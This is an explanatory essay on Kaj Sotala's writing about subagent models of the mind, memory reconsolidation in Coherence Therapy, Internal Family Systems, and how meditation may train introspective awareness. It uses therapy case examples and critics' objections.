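# Kaj Sotala on meditation, memory reconsolidation and integrating disagreeing subagents

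## What are subagents, and how can they be brought to agree?

Multiagent models of mind treat a person as a collection of subsystems that can hold different beliefs and pursue different goals. They offer an explanation for what philosophers call akrasia, the common experience of judging one action to be best and then taking another. Kaj Sotala described such a model in a series of posts begun in January 2019 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Sotala formerly did research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. He now works as an emotion coach and writes a Substack newsletter.

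People usually explain themselves and others as single agents who act on their beliefs to reach their goals. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence introduction*, calls this a "leaky abstraction", a programming term for a simplification that works until the details it hides produce something it fails to predict. The single-agent model fails to predict procrastination, for example, since an agent who wants to finish a tax return and knows how should simply do it. Sotala therefore builds a more detailed model from neuroscience, psychotherapy and the literature on meditation.

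Three of the 22 posts in Sotala's sequence *Multiagent Models of Mind* deal most directly with how conflicting beliefs come into agreement. "Integrating disagreeing subagents" (14 May 2019) compares techniques for settling inner conflicts. His summary of the book *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* (8 October 2019) takes a mechanism for changing emotional beliefs from three psychotherapists. "A mechanistic model of meditation" (6 November 2019) argues that meditation makes inner conflicts easier to notice. All three draw on two posts from January, one about consciousness and one about a form of therapy.

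### The workspace and the parts

The January post on consciousness summarises Stanislas Dehaene's 2014 book on global workspace theory, *Consciousness and the Brain*. According to this theory, a network in the brain links many otherwise separate areas, and a person is conscious of whatever the network currently contains. The network holds very little at a time. Sotala (2022), in *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"*, gives the example of a sudden noise. An auditory region monitors the surroundings without the person's awareness. When it registers a sound as important, it pushes the sound into the workspace, displacing whatever the person was thinking about. Once something is in the workspace, many subsystems synchronise their processing around it. This matters for inner conflict because information that sat in one local circuit becomes available to all the others, which can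 then change it.

The therapy is Internal Family Systems (IFS), which Richard Schwartz developed. In the interview *These parts will fight to the end to protect you* (Kseib, 2021), Schwartz describes the mind as naturally multiple, with "parts" that work like sub-personalities, and says that trauma forces some of them into harmful roles. IFS names three such roles. Exiles hold painful memories. Managers arrange a person's life so that nothing stirs the exiles, and firefighters act when something does, for instance by getting the person drunk after a romantic rejection. The client talks with these parts. The blog essay *What Is Going On In IFS?* describes a part that appears as a snake called Sabby, who has been sabotaging the client's relationship to prevent another heartbreak. The client bargains with Sabby and is supposed to discover Sabby's answers, not make them up.

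Sotala dismissed Internal Family Systems (IFS) as nonsense for years before trying it. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), he reports that it has helped him a great deal and adds that there is "conspicuously little peer-reviewed evidence" for it. His own parts do not talk, and feel to him more like bodily sensations and fragments of desire.

The series repeatedly uses the IFS term "blending", which means taking a part's perspective as simply true. Suppose a manager works to hide that a person is bad at something. While the person is blended with it, the defensive thoughts that arise whenever the subject comes up seem to be their own, and correct. Unblending means seeing the same thoughts as the output of one part of the mind. A common exercise for this is to picture the part as a figure some distance away.

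### What the word "subagent" commits Sotala to

Sotala regards parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times. He considers them more than a metaphor but less than full subminds. One of his examples is a "confuser" part, which makes a client confused whenever the client thinks about something unpleasant. He suggests that the client once felt uncomfortable and happened to become confused, which pushed the discomfort out of consciousness. A learning system in the brain registered the relief and began to repeat the confusion. A therapist who invites the client to "talk to the confuser" is bringing up a learned prediction that confusion will lessen discomfort.

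Calling such a pattern a subagent implies that its behaviour is easier to predict if we treat it as having beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. When a reader of the May post objected that "subagent" suggests too much strategy, Sotala replied that even a thermostat is technically an agent, though not a very strategic one.

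Sotala mainly compares a person to a parliament. We can treat a parliament as a single agent because it makes decisions by voting, but anyone who wants to predict those decisions should know how its members influence one another and what deals they strike. The same is true of a person whose goals interact.

A toy robot shows how subagents can reach a deal without negotiating. The robot can make cookies, poke its finger at a hot stove, or daydream. Its "cook" subagent votes for cookies and its "masochist" subagent votes for the stove. Its "safety" subagent votes against the stove but is indifferent between cookies and daydreaming. Sotala gives no tally, but a simple one shows why "safety" has to learn to vote for cookies. Suppose the action with the most votes wins and ties are broken at random. If "safety" votes for daydreaming, each action has one vote, and the robot burns its finger a third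 of the time. If "safety" votes for cookies, cookies win by two votes to one and the robot doesn't burn its finger.

The rule in Sotala's January post is less tidy. There, a random draw in proportion to votes decides what enters the workspace at each moment, and the robot acts on an intention only if it stays in the workspace for several moments. In any single draw the stove has a one-in-three chance however "safety" votes. The advantage of siding with "cook" comes from the need to be drawn repeatedly. If, for illustration, an action needs two draws in a row and each draw is independent, the numbers are these:

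| "Safety" votes for | Votes for cookies, stove, daydream | Stove wins, most votes decide | Stove wins, two draws in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daydream | 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 33% |
| Cookies | 2, 1, 0 | 0% | about 24% |

With three draws in a row, the chance of touching the stove under the alliance drops further, to about 15%. Under either rule, voting for cookies leads to fewer burns, so ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the habit. An observer can then say that "safety" has formed an alliance with "cook" because it believes this will keep the finger off the stove. Sotala grants that a purely mechanical description yields the same predictions, but he prefers to talk about alliances because people find them easier to reason with.

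Sotala also concedes that many of his examples could equally be described as one agent with conflicting beliefs. Another LessWrong writer, moridinamael, had described an agent with several goals that always picks whichever move brings it closest to satisfying one of them, and Sotala sees no way to settle whether that is one agent or many. Subagents are therefore a choice of description, useful when the interactions between goals are complicated, and a technique's success doesn't show that the mind contains them.

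### Why conflicts persist

Sotala uses "integration" for anything that resolves a conflict between subagents or between beliefs. This raises the question of why a brain does not integrate all the time and on its own.

Checking a set of beliefs for consistency by brute force means going through the combinations of true and false that they allow. Thirty yes-or-no beliefs allow over a billion combinations (2^30), and each further belief doubles the number. Cleverer procedures can often skip most of the combinations, but no known procedure stays fast for every set of beliefs, and a person has far more than thirty. Sotala takes this point from a LessWrong commenter and concludes that the brain tries to integrate beliefs when it detects a contradiction and otherwise leaves them alone.

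One reader thought that full integration would be harmful, because a rule that works in one domain may be useless in another. Sotala answered that keeping separate rules for separate domains does not feel like a conflict. A conflict arises only when two rules demand opposite things in a situation where both apply. A programmer told to apply a debugging habit to a friend, for example, will say that friends are not code and feel no conflict.

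Someone may notice a conflict between subagents and still not resolve it, because integration takes skill. Sotala compares this skill to running, which nearly every child learns but training can still improve a great deal.

Apart from any lack of skill, minds sometimes seem to resist an update. Sotala gives three reasons, without claiming the list is complete. First, a subagent may be protecting a goal. Someone who values loyalty to a friend may hold on to the belief that there is no good reason to drop the friend, and avoid any thought that would test it. Second, a subagent may be protecting the person's social standing. Sotala mentions political beliefs that are dangerous to express, and people who explain away every sign of a mistake because their identity rests on being good at something. Third, a subagent may be keeping a traumatic memory out of consciousness, as IFS managers do. If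 a manager stops someone from asking anyone out, re-examining the fear behind this would bring back the old rejections that the manager exists to suppress.

Sotala points out that learning the truth about the friend would end the friendship if other subagents strongly favour leaving and only the threatened belief holds them back. In that case, an outsider would be wrong to reassure the loyal subagent that the truth only opens the option of leaving. The subagent correctly predicts the loss it is resisting, and the person has other work to do before the belief can safely change.

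He gives the same explanation without referring to subagents. Most people would refuse to find out exactly how good heroin feels, even though trying it would make their beliefs about it more accurate, because they expect it to change what they want as well as what they know. Human values and beliefs are not separate, so a system that protects its present goals has reason to reject some information. Resistance to an update is therefore not always a malfunction, which complicates any therapy that aims to remove it.

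### Walter's role-play

The most detailed case in the May post comes from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which treats distress by examining the thoughts that accompany it. The psychiatrist David Burns describes the case in *When Panic Attacks*, and Sotala found it in *CBT In The Water Supply* (2015), a blog post by another psychiatrist, Scott Alexander.

Walter, a marriage and family therapist, attended a three-day workshop that Burns ran in Florida. He had been anxious and depressed for several months, since Paul, his partner of eight years, left him for someone else. He wrote down five negative thoughts, including that he must be impossible to live with and that he would never be in a loving relationship again. He believed all five very strongly. Burns asked whether he would say such things to a dear friend in the same position. Walter looked shocked and said he never would.

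Burns then played the friend, insisting that he was impossible to live with and that his breakup proved it, and Walter had to talk him out of it. Walter replied that the boyfriend had also been involved in the relationship, and that it had been reasonably successful for eight years. When Burns repeated this reasoning to him, Walter's face lit up and both men laughed. Walter now rated his sadness at 20%, down from 80%, his guilt, shame and anxiety at 10%, and his hopelessness at 5%. His loneliness and anger were gone.

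Alexander found this hard to reconcile with what he saw at work. When therapists asked his patients whether their negative thoughts were rational, the patients said that of course they weren't, and that knowing this didn't help. He speculated that CBT's ideas had spread so widely through popular culture that they no longer struck anyone as insights.

Sotala thinks Alexander missed the step that changed how Walter judged himself, which was the role-play. On his reading, Walter used one mental model to judge himself harshly and would have used another to judge anyone else in the same situation mildly. Burns's first question made Walter notice the contradiction, but neither model became active enough for its contents to change. The role-play forced Walter to apply the milder model at length to the details of his own case. He had to find the arguments himself and mean them, so he blended with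 that model and took its view as true. Once that view reached the self-critical model, the easiest way to remove the conflict was to revise the self-criticism.

This also accounts for Alexander's patients, who could say that their thoughts were irrational without ever having argued the opposing case from the inside. However, the story is weak evidence for the mechanism. The passage Alexander quotes includes no rating between the question and the role-play, so the claim that the question alone changed nothing depends on Burns's account. Walter also gave his final ratings on the spot, to the therapist who had led the exercise. The exercise might not have helped him at all, since he could have removed the contradiction by thinking of a reason why his case differed from the friend's.

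### Four principles

Sotala draws four principles from Walter's case and half a dozen other techniques. Walter's case illustrates selective blending, in which a person deliberately takes up one perspective in full and exposes it to its opposite. In another example, from the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen's book *Rethinking Positive Thinking*, someone enters fully into the fear of losing a daughter's love and then into a view that contradicts it. Here too, the mind may conclude that the fear was justified. Sotala warns that the book has been criticized and its studies may be cherry-picked, but he uses the anecdote because the technique has worked for him.

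Blending once with each side is not enough when both have a point. One subagent may want to take social risks while another wants to play safe, and a person who always obeyed either one would live badly. In such cases the subagents need a dialogue. In Internal Double Crux, a technique from a training organisation called the Center for Applied Rationality, the person speaks for each side in turn, for as many rounds as it takes them to agree. Sotala treats the role-play and Oettingen's exercise as dialogues that happened to end after one round. *Why Control Creates Conflict, and When to Open Instead*, an April 2026 essay that links to his post, recommends the same curiosity about the other side in quarrels over dirty dishes and gun laws.

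Combining perspectives means finding a description that takes both sides' concerns into account. Sotala borrows an example from Valentine Smith, a former instructor at the same organisation. A $50 parking ticket grows by $90 if the driver does not pay within 30 days. One part of the driver avoids the ticket because thinking about it is unpleasant, and another nags because the penalty would be worse. The driver would feel no such conflict about cashing a $90 cheque that expired in 30 days, yet the choice has the same structure, since acting in time leaves the driver $90 better off than not acting. Once the driver sees this, paying the ticket can start to feel like a gain. Smith insists that the new description must be true. Imagining the ticket as a time bomb might also get it paid, but it would not address either part's concern.

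Sotala applied the same principle to himself in the summer of 2017, using exercises from Steve Andreas's book *Transforming Your Self*. He had memories of acting selfishly as a child, which he took as proof that he was a terrible person. He added the qualifier that he had been a child, with a child's self-control. The memories could then coexist with his memories of being kind. He reports that a general feeling of shame went away and had not returned when he wrote the post almost two years later. This is a longer follow-up than in Walter's story, but it is still a single self-report.

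In all these cases the person already had the facts needed to settle the matter, but sometimes they have to gather new information. Someone with a phobia of dogs may believe the fear is irrational and still feel it. In exposure therapy, they look at a photograph of a dog, notice afterwards that nothing bad happened, and move in small steps towards real dogs. Each step should be a little frightening but never overwhelming. On Sotala's account, the frightened subagent's predictions repeatedly fail until it stops treating every dog as a danger, though a dog bite would reinforce its fear.

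Sotala presents these cases as illustrations. They are anecdotes, apart from exposure therapy, which has its own research literature. Each technique activates two conflicting models at once, but the May post does not explain what happens in the brain when one of them gives way, or why an old fear sometimes persists despite years of evidence against it. In the comments, a reader told Sotala that *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* claims to have found a single process behind all of these methods. Sotala replied that he should finally read it, and he published his summary five months later.

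## How is an entrenched emotional belief supposed to change?

Some fears survive years of contrary evidence. In *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, Ecker, Ticic and Hulley trace such fears to emotional memories that normally can't be revised. The three psychotherapists present memory reconsolidation as the only known process that makes these memories changeable at the synapses, the connections between nerve cells. When a memory is reactivated, it can be changed for a time before the brain stores it again. The steps of their method, Coherence Therapy, follow this process closely, but the method seems to be older than the explanation. According to Coherence Therapy's *Bibliography*, it was called Depth Oriented Brief Therapy before 2005, and the studies behind a central part of the explanation began to appear only in 2004.

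### What a schema contains

According to Sotala's *Book summary* (2019), the book's premise is that emotional learning drives much, perhaps most, of human behaviour. An intense experience leaves an unconscious model of what caused the feeling and what to do about it. The book calls this model a schema. The person usually notices only its output, such as an anxiety or a discouraging thought.

Their first detailed example is Richard, a man in his thirties. He had always done well at work and his colleagues admired him, but he rarely offered an opinion at the daily technical meeting. Whenever he considered speaking, he had thoughts such as "Who am I to think I know what's right?" The authors regard this self-doubt as a solution to a problem that Richard did not know he had.

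Richard's schema begins with memories of a domineering, overconfident father and of going without that father's love and understanding. Anything that resembles those scenes can set off the whole schema. The problem he learned from them is that confident people oppress others, so if he asserted himself, people would hate him as they hated his father. His solution is a general strategy of never showing confidence. To carry it out, he watches for any opinion forming in his mind and suppresses it with self-doubt. This tactic is the symptom that brought him to therapy. It makes him unhappy, but the schema predicts that speaking up would be worse.

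### How a memory becomes changeable

Consolidation is the process that first fixes a memory in the brain. By the authors' account, neuroscientists believed until 1997 that emotional learning was then permanent. Later experiments suggested that activating a memory could unlock it, and further studies from 2004 onwards suggested that activation alone was not enough. The person or animal also has to experience something that differs from what the memory predicts. The expected event may not happen, or it may be weaker or stronger than expected.

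The claimed sequence starts when something reactivates the memory. A prediction mismatch then unlocks it, and while it is unlocked, the new experience can change its contents. Finally, the brain stores the revised version. On this account, years of evidence can leave a fear unchanged if the evidence arrives while the schema is inactive, or if it never contradicts what the schema predicts.

The change affects the interpretation that produced the failed prediction. Someone who was once disliked may have concluded that they are inherently dislikable. If they later find that people like them, they can lose that belief while still remembering that they were disliked. Similarly, Richard could stop expecting people to hate him without forgetting what his father was like.

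### Richard's therapy, step by step

In Coherence Therapy, three steps make the schema and some contradictory knowledge accessible, three change the schema, and one checks the result.

1. Identify the symptom. Richard described his low confidence in concrete terms, as sceptical self-talk during a particular meeting.

2. Retrieve the schema. The therapist asked him to imagine making useful comments at the meeting and feeling sure of them, in order to find out what he expected to happen without the self-doubt. He became uncomfortable and said, "Now they hate me." Confidence, he realised, would make him an arrogant know-it-all like his father. He and the therapist put this belief on a card in the most emotional language they could find, and he read it every day and noticed how true it felt. As Ecker explains in *Interview part I*, people can change a position that they experience having, but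 not an unconscious one that they don't know they have.

3. Find contradictory knowledge. Two weeks later, Richard mentioned a meeting at which he had thought of a solution and kept quiet. A colleague then confidently proposed the same solution, and everyone looked pleased. Contradictory knowledge doesn't have to be more positive than the old belief, as long as both cannot be true.

4. Reactivate the schema. The therapist had Richard return in imagination to the moment when he held the idea back, and feel again his certainty that people would dislike him for saying it.

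5. Juxtapose the two. Richard relived what happened next, with his colleague speaking and the others responding warmly, while his old expectation was still vivid.

6. Repeat. The therapist described both "knowings" side by side at least four times, with long pauses, and favoured neither. Richard also took home a new card that stated both, since the brain may have stored the schema in several contexts or memory systems.

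7. Verify. When the therapist asked what it was like to see both, Richard burst out laughing and said, "How could I think that?" At a later session the therapist tried to provoke the old fear by asking about the danger of sounding like his father. Richard replied that it no longer troubled him, and that it seemed strange that it ever had.

The authors recognise erasure by three signs. The emotional reaction stops abruptly, and neither its old triggers nor other kinds of stress can bring it back. The thoughts, behaviour and bodily symptoms that expressed it also disappear permanently. The person stays free of them without effort. They hold that only reconsolidation produces these signs. Someone who trains an opposite habit keeps the old learning underneath and may relapse. Ecker (2020) adds in *Erasing Problematic Emotional Learnings* that if, in many cases, nullifying an emotional learning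 ends a symptom immediately and permanently, it is reasonable to conclude that memory caused the symptom.

Clinicians can observe these signs, but they can infer reconsolidation from them only by assuming that nothing else could produce the same result. One or two follow-up sessions also can't establish that a change is permanent. PJ Eby, a self-help coach who commented at length on Sotala's summary, has seen Richard's kind of bafflement in many clients. He calls it "change amnesia" and takes it as a good sign. But he also describes clients who try to be good students and play down any remaining bad feelings. Scott Alexander retold Richard's story and made fun of its neat ending by having the co-workers applaud and become psychotherapists that same day.

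Another reader had used the technique on himself with some success and found that a problem typically took about three attempts. Sotala suggested that each attempt might reach a copy of the schema from a different context, or one of several experiences that support it. This explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a symptom that returns can always count as evidence of another schema.

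### Why the therapist does not argue

*Unlocking the Emotional Brain* says that an entrenched emotional belief changes when the client feels both the belief and something incompatible with it to be vividly true. The book suggests that the brain then detects the contradiction and reorganises the beliefs to remove it. Coherence Therapy practitioners do not try to refute a belief, however unreasonable it sounds, because arguing may push it out of awareness before it is active enough to change. The book contrasts this with CBT, which it describes as labelling some beliefs irrational and trying to disprove them. Sotala adds that he has often heard people complain that CBT can belittle negative emotions that come from an accurate view of the world.

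He also considers the rule good practice outside therapy. Anyone who decides in advance which of two conflicting beliefs is rational will sometimes dismiss a true one. People may expect the update to go a certain way, but they have to take seriously the possibility that it won't. Sotala speculates that holding both beliefs at once also keeps the mind from discarding a whole model because part of it was wrong. Richard probably still thinks that some kinds of behaviour would make people hate him, but he no longer thinks that all confidence would.

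The reader who needed several attempts doubted that therapists are as neutral as this implies, arguing that if they begin by looking for a "symptom", they must have already decided that the beliefs behind it are false. Sotala answered that a symptom is something disruptive enough to send a person to therapy, and that disruptive beliefs can be true. He granted that the method assumes some belief is false, because otherwise reconsolidation would have nothing to correct, but said the therapist doesn't know at the start which one.

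### When nothing contradicts the belief

Juxtaposition requires knowledge that contradicts the belief, and sometimes none is available. Travis, a client in the book, expected nobody to care how he felt, and his therapist's attention contradicted that. Another client, Tómas, believed that nobody in his life really understood him, and he longed for understanding from someone important to him. He pointed out that a professional paid for empathy could never fill that role, so the evidence would have to come from someone in his own life. Sotala concludes that a schema may persist because it is correct, or because a person cannot easily disprove it even though it makes their life worse.

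Eby thought Sotala had overlooked another option. Memories contain evaluations as well as factual predictions, and a person can revise an evaluation without changing their mind about the facts. Tómas may be right that nobody understands him, but he has also learned that only certain people's understanding counts, and that he needs it from them. Eby considered these rules as open to reconsolidation as any other learning.

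The book contains a case of roughly this kind. Ted could not hold down a job, and his schema was that if his life was a mess, his father would have to admit to having been a terrible parent. The contradictory knowledge was that his father would never admit it. Ted could give up the strategy and still keep his low opinion of his father. Eby's proposal for Tómas goes further, because it would change what Tómas wants. Sotala told another reader that if nobody in your life understands your problems, it is valid to want someone who does. A therapist who removed that wish might relieve the distress but also take away a good reason to look for better company.

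### Can anyone hold two beliefs at once?

The instruction to experience two incompatible beliefs together is hard to reconcile with a global workspace that holds very little at a time. One reader tried it and noticed a gap of at least half a second between feeling the old belief and turning to the evidence against it. They asked whether they should try to shorten the gap, or whether switching every few seconds, or even every thirty, was enough.

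Sotala agreed that in some of the book's transcripts the two beliefs seem to alternate. He didn't think this mattered much, as long as both remain in a wider field of awareness where the discrepancy between them can register. He compared noticing the discrepancy to the moment when someone points out a mistake in what you just said and you go "oh". He suspected that a person who keeps switching without an "oh" either doesn't feel one of the beliefs as true or has identified the wrong belief. For example, someone might recall past successes to refute the belief that they always fail. But if they really believe that they must never succeed, because jealous people hurt successful ones, those memories don't contradict the belief.

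This is useful advice for someone who is stuck, but it is imprecise as theory, since Sotala does not say how the wider field relates to the workspace or how long a gap can be before the process fails.

The global workspace does help explain why some clients change as soon as they become conscious of a schema, before the therapist has arranged any juxtaposition. Carol felt close to her husband but avoided sex with him. Her schema held that expressing any sexuality would harm her daughter, as her own mother's overt sexuality had harmed her. Once she put this into words, it began to seem silly. The authors suggest that the brain automatically compares conscious beliefs with other things the person knows. Sotala connects this with the workspace, where any subsystem that receives the conscious belief may detect a conflict with its own model.

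### Schemas, subagents and mental mountains

Sotala thinks these schemas closely match the "parts" of IFS, and he says that many of the subagents in his series are probably schemas. But he has also used "subagent" for subsystems that recognise objects or do arithmetic, which do not fit the pattern of a remembered danger and a strategy for avoiding it.

Sotala also reads Walter's role-play as a straightforward case of juxtaposition. In his May post, he had already concluded that both models must be active before the mind can revise one, and he counts this independent agreement in the book's favour. But the role-play doesn't fit perfectly, because Walter recovered by arguing against his negative thoughts, which a Coherence Therapy practitioner would not encourage. Walter clearly felt that the milder view was true while he defended it, but it is less clear whether he also felt that the harsh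 view was true, since the therapist voiced it for him during most of the exercise.

Alexander responded to Sotala's summary in a November 2019 essay, "Mental Mountains". He was struck that Richard already had evidence against his fear, but it had never reached the schema. Richard felt as anxious as before even after he had worked out where the fear came from. Alexander pictures the mind as a landscape of valleys separated by mountains. Each valley has its own beliefs, and consciousness is a distant capital whose messengers can report what a valley's inhabitants think but rarely why. Two valleys can work on the same problem for years without exchanging anything, until therapy builds a road from the capital to both.

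Alexander thinks the brain has such mountains because it is often useful to keep contexts apart. He lived in Japan for a few years and learned how to behave there. When he returned to the United States, he dropped those habits without effort, apart from a tendency to bow when someone handed him something. A brain that applied every lesson everywhere would have mixed up the two countries, but one that separates contexts too readily might treat a friend in a red shirt and the same friend in a blue shirt as two people. No degree of separation avoids both errors, so some evidence will fail to reach beliefs it ought to change. This agrees with Sotala's earlier remark that separate rules for separate domains need not conflict, and it explains why the separation is sometimes harmful.

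If Alexander's explanation is right, removing the mountains also carries a risk. A commenter pointed out that wrong positions often have convincing arguments too, so a more open mind may change for the worse. Alexander agreed that people reason badly and would lose some correct beliefs in a general reshuffle. The best defence of therapy in that discussion was that it concentrates on a person's most dysfunctional beliefs, which have more room to improve than to get worse.

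### Eby's case against parts

If a schema is a set of learned predictions, calling it a subagent adds nothing, according to Eby. He argued that explaining a person as several smaller agents leaves agency unexplained and creates more things to explain. He redescribed the three IFS roles without subagents. In his account, some experiences are so painful that the brain reinforces whatever keeps them out of consciousness, whether denial, distraction or a long-term plan never to face rejection again. He also mentioned that people can often weaken a critical inner voice by imagining the same words in a squeaky tone, which would be odd if the voice belonged to an agent determined to criticise.

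He made a similar point about "objecting parts". In both IFS and Coherence Therapy, a change may stall because something in the client seems to oppose it, and the therapist has to deal with that first. Eby's example is Joe, whose mother punished him for bragging and told him that pride goes before a fall. Joe loses the belief that bragging leads to disaster and begins to promote his work, but he feels strangely bad about it and soon stops. He has also learned that a child who escapes punishment for bragging grows up selfish and friendless, so he goes on punishing himself. The change stalled because the therapist missed a second prediction that supported the first, not because an agent objected.

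Sotala replied in a post on 29 October 2019. He accepted most of the theoretical criticism and admitted that his language had slightly misled him when he wrote that subagents themselves learn by reinforcement. But he still saw little difference between an agent and a stored rule, since to him the rule describes how the agent works. He also thought that IFS at least improves on the idea of a unified mind, in which a self-destructive person must be stupid or irresponsible.

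Sotala defended IFS more confidently on practical grounds. He had found that it works on a wide range of problems and is fairly easy to learn. The same skills help with a false generalisation like Richard's, a poor strategy for a real problem, and a conflict between two sound goals. People using IFS also ask what a part fears would happen if it stopped doing its job. Richard's therapist explored much the same question through imagination.

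Sotala further argued that IFS clients don't need to search for specific counterevidence. He thinks that every such schema ultimately predicts an unbearable feeling. IFS clients recall the original memory from what they call Self, a calm state in which no part has taken over their perspective. If they remember the event and do not feel terrible, the prediction has failed, whatever the event was. This would make IFS a form of reconsolidation. *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* now seems to support this view, since Coherence Therapy lists IFS among the therapies whose cases the 2024 second edition uses to illustrate the process. Eby did not dispute this, but he thought that IFS therapists reach reconsolidation by accident and that it is quicker to aim for it.

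Therapies without parts also work, and Eby took this as proof that parts are unnecessary to the theory, but it does not show that they are a hindrance in practice. One reader could not think of any observation that would contradict IFS, or any finding that would distinguish a person who has subagents from one who behaves exactly as if they did. Eby replied that this was the problem, because one can explain any behaviour by inventing a part that wants it. A learned rule is more specific, because the therapist has to say what triggers it and how the client learned it.

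A few days after defending IFS, Sotala looked more closely at how he worked on himself. He noticed that his parts had never seemed much like people and that he had mostly worked directly with memories. He wrote that perhaps his IFS "had actually been more Coherence Therapy all along".

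## How could meditation help settle inner conflicts?

Richard had to notice his belief about confidence before he could revise it, and a therapist helped him do so. In a November 2019 post, Sotala argues that meditation trains the same kind of noticing, so that a person catches such beliefs during an ordinary day. He calls it introspective awareness, a term from *The Mind Illuminated*, a manual by the meditation teacher Culadasa. Culadasa distinguishes several kinds of introspection, which Sotala merges for simplicity.

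### Being aware, and knowing that one was

Sotala explains the idea with a robot in an earlier post, *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending*. The robot's workspace holds one thing at a time:

1. It's raining outside.
2. Battery low.
3. Technological unemployment protestors are outside.
4. Battery low.
5. I'm now recharging my battery.

At step 1, the robot is aware of the rain. From step 2 onwards, it doesn't know that it thought about rain, unless some subsystem kept a record. If one did, that subsystem can put the record into the workspace at step 6, as "At time 1, there was the thought that it's raining outside." This is a moment of introspective awareness, because it describes the robot's own thinking. Other subsystems can now act on it.

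People lose track of their thoughts in much the same way. When Sotala began checking during walks what he had been thinking a few seconds earlier, he realised that he usually came home with no memory of 95% of what he had thought about. Much of it was useless rumination. This frustrated him, and he seems to have ruminated less afterwards.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore has students ask themselves "Am I conscious now?" many times a day, and they become less and less sure that they were conscious a moment before. Blackmore concludes that there is no stream of consciousness, only a story that the brain makes up when someone asks. Sotala thinks the students may have been conscious without noticing it. Researchers who study mind wandering make a similar distinction. *A primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia* contrasts "tuning out" with "zoning out". A student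 tunes out when they are reading a book chapter and know that their mind has wandered to holiday plans, while a driver zones out when they drift off at a red light and only a car horn brings them back.

### An inner sense

Sotala proposes that introspective awareness works like sight or hearing. A subsystem takes in the workspace's recent contents, re-encodes them to highlight certain features, and sends the result back.

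The re-encoding changes how the rest of the mind responds. If the robot's workspace contains "it's raining outside", every subsystem treats the rain as a fact. If it contains "sensor 62 is reporting that it's raining outside", a subsystem with information about the sensors can add that sensor 62 is right only 38% of the time. In a person, "I am a bad person" becomes "there was the thought that I am a bad person", so the person can question whether it is true.

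Anxiety works similarly on this account. When it enters the workspace, it sets off the responses it evolved to produce, such as planning an escape. Those plans enter the workspace too, so the person alternates between feeling anxious and thinking about how to get away. A representation of the anxiety doesn't set off the same responses, and it takes up moments that the anxiety would otherwise fill. Suppose anxiety would have filled eight moments out of ten, and a representation of it takes over four of those. The escape planner is then triggered half as often, and the person can examine the feeling without being so bothered by it. Sotala thinks this is why Richard became more thoughtful when his therapist asked him to attend to his discomfort.

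Unblending is therefore a matter of degree. Someone who is angry with a friend may have enough introspective moments to know that the anger is unfair, but still have enough angry thoughts without that awareness to speak sharply. With more practice, they recognize nearly every angry thought as one subagent's opinion.

The comparison with the senses also suggests that people could get better at introspection. In a 2001 review of sensory training, Gilbert, Sigman and Crist listed visual acuity and telling apart hues and pitches among the abilities that improve with practice. According to a theory that Sotala takes from Dehaene's book, the brain was already processing the finer details before training, and training builds the circuits that bring them into consciousness. If so, learning to hear small differences in pitch is a form of introspection. To learn to observe their own thoughts in the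 same way, people need some way to tell whether they have observed them correctly.

### The training loop

In *The Mind Illuminated*, the meditator tries to keep attention on the breath, but no single subsystem controls what stays in the workspace. A subsystem that plans meals competes with this intention and often wins, because planning dinner has been rewarding in the past. Five minutes later, the meditator has decided what to have for dinner and suddenly remembers the breath.

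Meditators who notice that their mind has wandered are instructed to take satisfaction in having noticed, and then to return to the breath. On Sotala's account, the satisfaction rewards the subsystem that produced the moment of awareness, making it slightly more likely to activate next time. By the same logic, a meditator who gets annoyed at every lapse is punishing the noticing. As the cycle of noticing and reward repeats, the lapses become shorter.

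Meditators can deceive themselves about how well they are following the breath while stray thoughts still come and go alongside it. A subsystem that tracks the breath keeps finding it and signals that all is well, but misses the distractions in between because it does not check for them. Thinking "I am meditating well" is also pleasant, so the thought can become a habit that continues even when the person is not following the breath.

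The remedy is to watch for distractions as well, and to trace each one back to its source. Suppose the smell of cookies makes a meditator think of cookies, and then of dinner. If they catch themselves then and retrace their thoughts, they find that the smell came first. They can then treat the smell as an example of what to look for, and next time they may notice it before a train of thought develops. Sotala compares this to learning to ride a bicycle. A beginner first learns to correct a steep tilt, then the smaller tilt that comes before it, and eventually tilts they couldn't notice at first.

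*Recognizing Mind Wandering* (Kavi, Friedman and Patow, 2026) describes a computer simulation of breath meditation with a design similar to Sotala's. Mental contents compete for a limited workspace, and a separate monitor recognises lapses. Recognition could begin while the distraction still held the workspace, and attention sometimes returned to the breath without any recognition. Sotala's version is stricter, since his workspace holds one item at a time and the meditator returns by noticing the lapse. The simulation shows that such a design can produce the cycle of wandering and returning, but it includes no measurements of meditators that could show whether Sotala is right.

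### From noticing to changing a belief

Sotala expects that once introspective awareness carries over into daily life, it will make people aware of the assumptions behind their unwanted reactions when those reactions occur. The more of these assumptions become conscious, the more contradictions the brain can detect and resolve.

Sotala gives a personal example in *Insight meditation, enlightenment, what's that all about?*. He once had the thought that he could never be happy, and it seemed to him a plain fact about himself. When he looked at why he thought so, he found that he pictured a happy person as strongly extraverted, while he saw himself as an introvert. As soon as he noticed the connection, it was obvious to him that introverts can be happy too, and the thought disappeared.

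He expects the same process to expose bad bargains, in which the mind inflicts a small pain to avoid a larger one. For instance, people make themselves feel guilty to get work done, and someone who notices this may find a way to work without the guilt.

This account is in some tension with juxtaposition, which requires the old belief to feel true, because introspective awareness makes the belief feel like only a thought. A meditator who labels every anxious prediction as soon as it appears might stay calm but never activate the prediction strongly enough to change it. Partial unblending may be more useful, because the belief still has emotional force and the person can also see that it is a belief. If so, more introspective awareness is not always better for changing beliefs.

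### Does meditation sharpen introspection?

Introspection seems trainable. *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* reports an experiment in which two groups practised a visual task over eight sessions. The first group, of 29 people, received feedback on how well their confidence matched their performance, while the second, of 32, received feedback only on their answers. The first group's confidence became better calibrated, even on a memory test they had not practised. But the participants did not meditate, and an experimenter scored their judgments. Meditators have to score their own, so they can believe they are following the breath when they are not.

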